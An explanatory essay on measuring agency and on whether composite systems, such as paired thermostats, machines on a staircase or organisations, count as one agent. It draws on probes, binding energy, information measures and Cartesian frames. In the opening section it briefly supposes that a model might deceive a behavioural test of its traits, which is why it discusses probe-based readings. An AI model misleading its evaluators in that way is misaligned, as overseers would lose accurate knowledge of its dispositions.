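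They want to read the values from inside the model. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers train to detect something, such as persistence, in the numbers a network produces as it works. Researchers could then push those numbers in the direction that the probe has identified:

h ← h + αv

Here *h* is the network's internal state at some layer, *v* is the direction and α is the size of the push. A user would set a slider between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and the system would adjust α until the probe's reading matched the slider. Boddy and Joseph hope deception would be harder with this method than with a test of what the model writes.

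A push of size 1 shifts the reading by one standard deviation on a set of test cases. This gives each dimension a unit, but the unit depends on the test cases. It doesn't give the dimension a natural zero, so a slider in the middle doesn't mean an absence of persistence, just as 0 °C doesn't mean an absence of heat. One standard deviation could also be a much smaller change in behaviour in a model whose persistence hardly varies than in another model, even though Boddy and Joseph expect the settings to mean the same across models.

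The proposal reports no experiments, and its conclusion calls for validation across different kinds of system and task. Its main support is a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and economic status. The study shows that the technique can work for some properties, but not that a model represents its own persistence in a similar way, or that changing the representation would change what the model does over a long task.

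Boddy and Joseph also want to measure agency separately from intelligence, but this may be difficult for goal persistence as they define it. A persistent system adapts its strategy when the first attempt fails, and a more capable system will usually find more alternatives. A test would have to distinguish a system that stops pursuing its goal from one that cannot find another strategy.

Their examples show why the profile is hard to reduce to a single level. They suggest that an AI system running critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, while a research assistant could have more independence. If the infrastructure system is more persistent than the assistant, neither has more agency on every dimension. Yet they propose legal limits on how much agency developers may build into a system. A regulator could limit each dimension separately, but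 one overall limit would require weighting the dimensions, and the proposal doesn't provide weights.

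## When two systems make one agent

Every measure of agency applies to a system that someone has already chosen, and the formulas allow that person to choose two systems together. A thermostat in Leeds and a thermostat in Lyon can be treated as one system in a calculation, just as the sensor and switch of a single thermostat can. Someone who thinks that agency can be arbitrarily weak might call the two thermostats one agent with nothing holding it together, as one could call two independent atoms a molecule with zero binding energy.

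### A molecule with zero binding energy

The *binding energy* of a two-atom molecule is the energy needed to pull the atoms apart, which equals the energy of the separate atoms minus the energy of the pair. For ordinary hydrogen it is about 4.5 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is the energy an electron gains by crossing a potential difference of one volt. ComPADRE's *Chemical bonding* instead gives binding energy a negative sign and calls the positive quantity "bond energy". The University of Oxford's *Bonds Between Atoms* sets the zero of energy at two hydrogen atoms infinitely far apart. Those atoms do not interact, so they have no bond and their binding energy is zero.

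The binding energy of two helium atoms is close to zero. They attract each other only by the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between neutral atoms. In *Imaging the He2 quantum halo state using a free electron laser* (2016), Zeller, Kunitski and colleagues knocked an electron out of each atom in a pair, so that the two charged atoms flew apart, and calculated how far apart they had been from the energy of the explosion. Over many explosions, the probability of finding the atoms at a given distance falls exponentially as the distance grows, and the steepness of the fall gives a binding energy of 151.9 ± 13.3 billionths of an electronvolt. The bond is about 30 million times weaker than hydrogen's. According to *Probing the helium dimer by relativistic highly-charged projectiles* (2021), the atoms spend four-fifths of their time between about 14 and 250 ångströms apart (an ångström is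 a ten-billionth of a metre), although their attraction is strongest at about 3 ångströms.

A binding energy can have any value between helium's and hydrogen's, or below helium's, but whether two atoms have a *bound state*, in which they stay together unless something disturbs them, is a yes-or-no matter. Their energy is lowest at one particular distance, and a graph of energy against distance has a dip there, called a well. Quantum mechanics requires the atoms to keep moving even in their lowest energy state. If this motion takes more energy than the depth of the well, they have no bound state. The helium well is about 6,000 times deeper than the binding energy, so the motion takes up nearly all of its depth. If one of the atoms is helium-3, which has one neutron fewer, the forces are practically the same, but the lighter atom moves more and the pair has no bound state.

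The mathematics is simplest for a well with a flat bottom and vertical sides. In three dimensions, a well of depth *V* and radius *a* has a bound state only if *V* is greater than

V₀ = π²ħ² / (8ma²)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *m* the reduced mass of the pair. Just above this limit, the binding energy is approximately

E = (π²/16) × (V − V₀)² / V₀

A well 1% deeper than the limit has a binding energy of only 0.006% of its depth. As the well deepens past the limit, the binding energy rises continuously from zero, very slowly at first, like the light machine's control near chance. Below the limit there is no molecule, and so no binding energy, even a small one. The limit depends on the number of dimensions, since in one dimension every attractive well has a bound state, however shallow.

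The comparison therefore supports both sides. Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees can point out that binding energy fades smoothly to zero. Someone who wants a dividing line can reply that two atoms infinitely far apart are not a very weak molecule, because nothing would bring them back together. Deciding which point applies to agents requires a quantity that corresponds to binding energy and a reason to think that agents have something like a bound state.

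### Two thermostats

Entropy reduction, the measure of strength of control used for the light machine, provides one candidate. Suppose two houses are each equally likely to be at 18 °C or 22 °C in the morning, independently of each other. Each has a thermostat that can heat and cool, and brings its house to 20 °C. Each thermostat removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and together they remove 2. The counterpart of binding energy is the surplus that the two achieve together over what each achieves alone:

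surplus = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits

The pair of thermostats still satisfies the definition of an agent as a controller coupled to a representation. Its output changes the temperature of the two houses, its two readings carry 2 bits of information about them, and the output depends on the readings. The definition doesn't require a reading in one house to affect the heater in the other. If removing more entropy means having more agency, the pair also has twice the agency of either thermostat, and a million unconnected thermostats have a million times the agency of one.

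Joslyn's mathematical definition of a system also allows such pairs. He defines a system as the set of joint states its parts can be in, and its *constraint* as the set they cannot be in. In his example, one part has three states and another has two, and the constraint excludes three of the six combinations. A lever is a system of this kind because only some positions of the rock and the board produce a lifting action. If every combination is possible, the constraint is empty and Joslyn calls the system *degenerate*. The two thermostats form a degenerate system because their switches can be on or off in all four combinations, much as the two distant atoms form a molecule with zero binding energy.

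The surplus can also be negative. If both thermostats are in the same room and either could hold the temperature alone, each removes 1 bit by itself and the two together also remove 1 bit, so the surplus is −1 bit. Redundancy lowers the surplus, but it doesn't make two parts any less part of one thing. Most people can live with one kidney, for example, yet a person's two kidneys belong to the same organism.

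### Two machines and one light

Suppose a staircase light has two switches upstairs and two downstairs, and flipping any one of the four reverses the light. Each day begins with the light off. Someone upstairs tosses a coin and flips the first upstairs switch if it lands heads, and someone downstairs does the same with the first downstairs switch. A machine upstairs then flips the second upstairs switch if the first has moved, and otherwise does nothing. A machine downstairs follows the same rule on its own floor. Neither machine can detect the light or what happens on the other floor.

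| First switch upstairs | First switch downstairs | Light without machines | Light with upstairs machine only | Light with both machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flipped | Not flipped | Off | Off | Off |
| Flipped | Not flipped | On | Off | Off |
| Not flipped | Flipped | On | On | Off |
| Flipped | Flipped | Off | On | Off |

The light is on when the total number of flips is odd. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for the two coin tosses and *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the machines' actions, each equal to 1 for a flip and 0 for none, the state of the light is the parity of all four:

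z = x₁ + x₂ + a₁ + a₂ (mod 2)

Without the machines, the light is on half the time. If only one machine works, it is still on half the time, because the toss on the other floor makes the result random. With both machines, it is always off. Either machine alone therefore removes 0 bits and the two together remove 1, a surplus of 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd's bound gives the same limits, since one toss alone carries no information about the light, while both together determine it.

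No signal passes between the machines, so binding measured by interaction is zero, even though binding measured by results is 1 bit. Conversely, if the two thermostats send each other their readings by radio, and each stores what it receives without using it, they interact but the surplus in results is still zero.

The entropy the machines remove doesn't show that they share a purpose, since they would remove just as much if the upstairs machine followed the opposite rule and the light ended up on every day. Someone who wants the stairs to be dark has to choose the two rules together, and this shared design, made before anyone turned the machines on, is the most plausible thing that makes them one system.

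The surplus also depends on the wiring. If an electrician connects the upstairs switches to one light and the downstairs switches to another, each machine removes 1 bit from its own light and the surplus falls to zero, although neither machine has changed. The surplus is therefore a property of the whole system, including the lights. Principia Cybernetica's *Agent* still suggests a reason to treat the machines as one agent. On its account, an agent can perform several actions but each action has only one agent, which can call on "subcontractor" agents if the action is complex. If keeping the stairs dark is a single action, the pair must be its agent.

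This surplus has no threshold, whereas a bound state does. It shrinks smoothly to zero as either machine's error rate approaches one in two. For example, if each machine misreads its switch one time in ten, the light is on 18% of the time and the surplus is 0.32 bits.

### Tests of unity

*Total correlation*, which Satosi Watanabe introduced in 1960, extends mutual information to any number of parts. It is the sum of the parts' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

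TC = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

The switches of the two thermostats have an entropy of 1 bit each and 2 bits jointly, so their total correlation is zero. The same is true of the actions of the two machines on the stairs. If we add the light as it would have been without the machines, the three variables have 1 bit each but only 2 bits jointly, because the two tosses determine the light. The total correlation is then 1 bit, but it is between the tosses and the light, and would exist even if nobody had installed the machines. Total correlation can also be positive when two systems don't form one agent. If a cold front cools both houses on the same mornings, the thermostats switch on together and share up to 1 bit without affecting each other.

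*Integrated information* is meant to avoid this by looking at causes. Researchers cut a system in two, calculate how much the cut reduces the system's power to determine its own past and future states, and choose the cut that reduces it least. The size of that reduction indicates how far the system is more than two separate halves. The system's overall integrated information, Φ, is zero if some cut causes no reduction. When several candidate systems overlap, the one with the largest Φ defines the integrated system's border.

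Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, used Φ to look for the border of an agent. Their model has three two-state units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment influences the sensor, which influences the motor, which in turn influences the environment. An extra connection runs from the motor back to the sensor. When this connection is weak, the whole loop has the highest Φ, so there is no separate agent. When it is strong, the sensor and motor together have the highest Φ, but they are then almost unaffected by the environment. At a strength of around 1.1, the border shifts between including the environment and excluding it.

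Aguilera and colleagues propose that this movement is a sign of agency, because an agent can open and close its links with its surroundings. If Δ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole loop, their measure is

A = average of |Δ| − |average of Δ|

If Δ is always 0.2, *A* is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If Δ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, *A* is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. They also evolved simulated agents that had to stay in whichever of two squares was lit while the light moved at random, and report that agents that solved harder versions of the task were near a similar transition. The measure can describe agents whose borders shift, such as a person who picks up a tool. But *A* is also positive in the first model, which has no task, so a shifting border is not evidence that a system is pursuing anything.

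For the two thermostats, a cut between the houses changes nothing, so the Φ of the pair is zero. The same is true of a cut between the two machines. Φ is still zero if the light is included, because the machines affect the light but the light affects neither of them, and in the standard version of the theory, a system in which influence runs only one way has a Φ of zero.

In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues look for unity over time, describing individuals as aggregates that carry information from their own past into their future. The simplest form of their measure is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next one. They distinguish organismal, colonial and environmentally driven individuality by how much of this information depends on the surroundings, and apply the idea at every scale from molecules to cultures.

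The simplified thermostat and its room cycle through four joint states: on at 19 °C, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. If we know only that the thermostat is on, it is equally likely to be on or off at the next step, so its own state carries 0 bits about its future. The temperature alone carries 1 bit about the next temperature. Together, the thermostat and the room carry 2 bits, because each joint state determines the next. That is 1 bit more than the sum of what they carry separately, and this surplus is what makes them count as one individual. Two such houses at independent points in the cycle carry 4 bits, exactly twice as much as one, so grouping them adds no information. This result fits the intuition about the two houses, but it counts the room as part of the individual, whereas most people would say that the thermostat controls the room. On the stairs, today's coin tosses reveal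 nothing about tomorrow's, so the two machines carry no information about the future, separately or together.

The economist Herbert Simon gave a test based on speed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the components within each part interact much more strongly than the parts do with each other. Over short periods, the parts behave almost independently, and over long periods each depends on the others only through their overall state. One of his examples is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles within each room. Suppose a temperature difference between cubicles halves every ten minutes, and a difference between rooms halves every ten hours. After an hour, 2% of the difference between cubicles remains, compared with 93% of the difference between rooms. Someone studying that hour can treat each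 room as one thing. After three days, less than 1% of the difference between rooms remains, so someone studying the building over weeks can treat all of it as one thing.

Thermostats in semi-detached houses would be nearly decomposable in this way, because a little heat leaks through the shared wall. Thermostats in separate houses are completely decomposable, and so are the machines on the stairs.

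| Test | Two thermostats | Two machines on the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus in entropy removed | 0 | 1 bit |
| Total correlation between the controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated information of the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Extra information about its own future | 0 | 0 |
| Decomposability | Complete | Complete |

The thermostats count as two systems on every test. The only reason to count the machines as one agent is the surplus in their results, and rewiring the light removes that surplus. If being one agent should depend on the system itself and not on its task, the machines are two agents whose actions happen to have a joint result.

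### Gaps between strong and weak links

In practice, few pairs of systems are as separate as the two thermostats. People breathe the same air, houses share an electricity grid, and any two masses attract each other. If any interaction were enough to make two systems one, everything would be part of a single system.

In an online discussion of agency, one participant argued that boundaries between systems need not be arbitrary just because the links between them vary in strength. A chair and the floor under it attract each other slightly, and a few strong bonds may even form where they touch. But a chart of all the bond strengths would show a gap between the strong bonds within each object and the much weaker ones between them. That gap doesn't depend on the observer's concepts. The participant applied the same argument to two people exchanging comments online, since far more information flows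 within each brain than between the two people.

A 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that speech in many languages carries about 39 bits per second. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. By these rough figures, a conversation carries information about 250,000 times more slowly than the connection between one participant's eye and brain.

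The gap between strong and weak links matters more than whether links exist. Suppose ten people form two groups of five, with a link of strength 1 between members of the same group and no links across groups. Adding a link of strength 0.001 between every two people would technically make the network fully connected, but the two groups would still be clear from the link strengths.

The reply in the discussion was that even the gap belongs to somebody's model of the world, which repeats the argument about map and territory. A more specific problem is that a chart can have several gaps. In a wooden chair, strong bonds hold each molecule together, weaker bonds join neighbouring molecules in the fibres, and only glue or screws may hold the legs to the seat. Different gaps would pick out the molecules, the legs and the whole chair. The participant who proposed the argument accepted that a description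 need not use the largest gap.

Gaps can also close gradually. Strengthening the links across the two groups of five from 0.001 to 0.1, then 0.5 and finally 1 turns the two groups into one, with no obvious point at which the change happens. The argument thus gives some borders an objective basis without making every border sharp. It also shows only where one thing ends and another begins, which isn't enough to identify agents, since a chair is well separated from the floor but is not an agent.

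### The argument from vagueness

Some philosophers hold that whether two things make up a third can't be a matter of degree. David Lewis gave the argument in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), and Theodore Sider developed it in *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001). Suppose that some things make up a larger object and others don't. There would then be a series of cases, each hardly different from the next, running from things that make up an object to things that don't. The series would contain either a sharp cut-off or borderline cases. A sharp cut-off would be arbitrary, because the cases on either side of it would be almost identical. Borderline cases would make it vague how many things exist, which the argument holds is impossible.

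To see why that would be a problem, imagine a world that contains two particles without parts. If they make up a further object, the world contains three things, and if they don't, it contains two. Logicians can write "there are exactly two things" as

∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (z = x ∨ z = y))

The sentence uses only "there is", "every", "and", "or", "not" and "is identical to". Lewis and Sider hold that none of these is vague the way "heap" and "bald" are, so the sentence must be definitely true or definitely false. They conclude that any things at all together make up an object, even the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. One could instead conclude that things never make up a further object.

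Critics dispute both steps. Peter van Inwagen accepts that it can be vague whether some things make up another, and therefore that existence can be vague. Others accept a sharp cut-off. The helium atoms partly support this second view, because whether two atoms have a bound state has a sharp, non-arbitrary answer, but no such limit is known for the legs and seat of a chair.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't rule out two agents making up a further agent to a greater or lesser degree, because "agent" is not a logical word. "There are exactly two agents" can be vague, just as "there are exactly two bald men" can be vague even when it is certain how many men there are. Lewis's conclusion makes the molecule comparison easier to accept. If any two things make up an object, the two thermostats do, and we can ask how strongly this object is an agent without asking whether it exists.

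The argument would apply to agents only if a new agent had to be a new thing in addition to the objects. Someone who believes that every agent has a conscious point of view might find it incredible that the number of points of view could be vague. That would be a claim about consciousness, and it would need its own defence, since "conscious", like "agent", is not a logical word.

### Teams as Cartesian frames

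Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe agents in a way that allows unrestricted combination. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a rule that gives the outcome of each combination. For example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and rates each outcome with a number:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
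|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the driver doesn't know about the country road, the frame has only the first two rows. A driver who knows all three roads can do everything the less informed driver can, and can also guarantee a 6. Mathematical maps between frames, called *morphisms*, make such comparisons exact. They match each option of one agent with an option of the other, and each state of the second environment with a state of the first, so that the outcomes agree.

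The same world can have many frames. A corporation may be one agent at one level of description, while its sales and finance departments and each employee are agents at others. Garrabrant and colleagues call the smaller agents *subagents*. They also treat a person who has made a commitment as a subagent of the same person before the commitment, because the person had more options then.

Combining agents can create abilities that none of them had. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a red button, and all that matters is whether at least one of them does. Each can ensure that the button is pressed, but neither can prevent it alone, because the other may press it. The team can do either, so it has complete control of the button. The team's frame also contains information that the members' frames lack. From Alice's and Bob's separate frames, one can tell that something else in the world can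 press the button, but not whether a third person could also press it. If the outcomes recorded who pressed, one could reconstruct the team's frame from the separate frames.

The thermostats and the machines on the stairs differ in what each member can guarantee alone. Each thermostat can guarantee that its own house reaches 20 °C, and the team's guarantee for both houses only combines these two results. On the stairs, neither machine can guarantee anything about the light, whichever rule it follows. Together they can guarantee that it is off or guarantee that it is on, so the team has an ability that is not the sum of its members' abilities.

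However, Alice and Bob are a team in this sense even if they have never met and would press the button for opposite reasons. The framework describes what the two could do if something chose for both, but not whether anything does. In this it resembles Lewis's view that any two things make up an object. Garrabrant and colleagues hope it will help establish when people who work together are one composite agent, and help ask whether a group's values match those of its members.

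### Groups that are agents

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, proposes a condition for group agency that Alice and Bob would fail. He counts corporations, political parties and universities as group agents. Reading groups, groups of friends and couples are mere collectives, even though their members share intentions, because whatever these groups do depends directly on what their members want.

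His evidence is that a group agent's aims can differ from those of its members. Most of a company's workforce can go on strike, which would make no sense if the company's aims always matched theirs. Apple carried on much as before after Steve Jobs died. On this view, a group agent limits what its members do in their roles and keeps its identity when they leave, just as a person remains the same person while eating and breathing replace the matter in their body.

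The condition comes from the enactive tradition to which Barandiaran and colleagues belong. A group agent is an *autonomous* system, meaning that its processes produce and sustain it, and that it runs down or fails if any of them stops. Physical cohesion is neither necessary nor enough. A company's parts may be on different continents, while a small rock moves as one when somebody kicks it but does nothing to replace material it loses. Things that a system only depends on are not parts of it. A business fails without customers, as an animal dies without food, but the customers belong to its environment.

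Neither artificial pair meets this condition. If one thermostat breaks, the other works as before. If one machine on the stairs breaks, the light becomes unpredictable, but the other machine goes on flipping its switch as before. The pairs also gain no agency on the scale of Babcock and McShea, who look for levels of hierarchy inside an agent, because placing two controllers side by side adds no level above them.

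An autonomous group comes closest to a molecule in a bound state, because something about its parts keeps them together. A firm that replaces departing employees and worn-out equipment faster than it loses them can last indefinitely, while one that falls slightly short will eventually close. There may therefore be a sharp line between the two, as there is for a protocell that rebuilds its membrane. But a firm below that line can still sign contracts and sue its competitors, even if it is certain to close in ten years.

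Lewis-Martin's distinction is also less sharp than it looks. A reading group may elect a treasurer, adopt rules for admitting members, then rent a room in its own name and hire someone to run it. By the end it could be an association that outlives all its founders, although no single step seems to turn it from a collective into an agent. The condition that the group fails if *any* constituent process stops also needs care, because someone has to decide which activities count as constituent processes. A university that closes its canteen does not fail, so the canteen can't be one of them.

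He gives a practical reason for distinguishing collectives from group agents. If a collective does something unjust, its members are responsible, and the remedy is to change how they think or act. If a group agent does something unjust, changing its members may achieve little, and the group's structure or incentives have to change.

### Agents made of agents

A group of agents can itself be an agent. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, calls the larger agent a *superagent* and its members subagents. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes a superagent from several agents in the same place. As a working test, he asks whether Dennett's intentional stance is useful for both the group and its members. Attributing strategies to a corporation as well as to its employees is often useful, but attributing goals to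 a crowd in a shopping centre adds little.

By this test, the two thermostats are not a superagent, because "the pair wants both houses at 20 °C" predicts exactly what two separate descriptions predict. The case of the machines on the stairs is less clear. "The pair wants the stairs dark" is short and predicts the result accurately, and no goal about the light fits either machine alone, because neither affects how often the light is on. But "each machine copies the first switch on its floor" is just as short and also predicts every movement.

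A superagent may be much weaker than its subagents. Kulveit's example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency, but much less than the people who belong to it. The helium pair is similar, because it is held together much more weakly than each of its atoms. Removing an electron from a helium atom takes 24.6 eV, more than 100 million times the energy needed to separate the two atoms.

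Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of such hierarchies, comparable to what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. It should describe members and groups with the same kind of mathematical object, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract. It should also represent beliefs and goals, and cover conflicts between levels, including cases where a group gains agency at its members' expense. He considers Cartesian frames a good attempt but better suited to actions than to beliefs and goals. This limitation matters for the thermostats and for Alice and Bob, because their options can always be combined even though their goals may be impossible to combine.

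He also applies the idea within a single mind. A person may suppress some desires or look for arrangements that satisfy several, and an AI system may have parts trained towards different aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. If so, a human being is one agent partly because of how their desires interact, and the question of what binds two agents together also applies to things that everybody counts as a single agent.

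### Planning in one system, acting in another

In the cases so far, each part is a controller, but other composites have parts that would control little by themselves. Some writers on artificial intelligence divide what an agent needs into goals, awareness of its situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to carry out plans, and point out that these can come from different systems. A patient may have goals but leave the diagnosis and treatment plan to a doctor. An executor plans and acts to carry out the wishes in a dead person's will. A company has a legal duty to its shareholders and can sign contracts, but its board makes the decisions.

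A simple example is a rally car at a series of junctions, where the correct turn is equally likely to be left or right. Only the navigator can see the map, and only the driver can steer. Neither alone removes any uncertainty about whether the car will turn correctly. When the navigator calls out the direction, the two together remove 1 bit of uncertainty at each junction, so the surplus is 1 bit.

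The surplus is the same as on the stairs, but here it depends on a signal. It disappears if the intercom breaks and falls to 0.53 bits if the driver mishears one call in ten. Binding by results and binding by interaction therefore agree for the car, and a cut between the navigator and the driver would show this.

A thermostat has the same structure inside, since its sensor and switch can control the heating only when a wire connects them. The definition of an agent as a controller coupled to a representation therefore already requires some binding, because the representation has to affect the output. But it doesn't require any link between one controller and another, so two unconnected thermostats can together satisfy it. Someone could add that every part of an agent's representation must be able to affect every part of its output. That would exclude the pair of thermostats and keep the rally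 crew, but it would also exclude people, because what someone reads has no influence on some of their reflexes. A weaker version would require only that an agent can't be divided into parts that never affect each other, but then one faint radio signal between the two houses would be enough to make the thermostats one agent.

Dividing an agent's work also makes the agent's boundary harder to find. If a person hires a company to build a house, the builders make many decisions that the customer never hears about. We can describe the builders as a tool of the customer, as agents in their own right, or as parts of a larger agent that includes the customer. The house and the signals between the customer and the builders are the same under all three descriptions.
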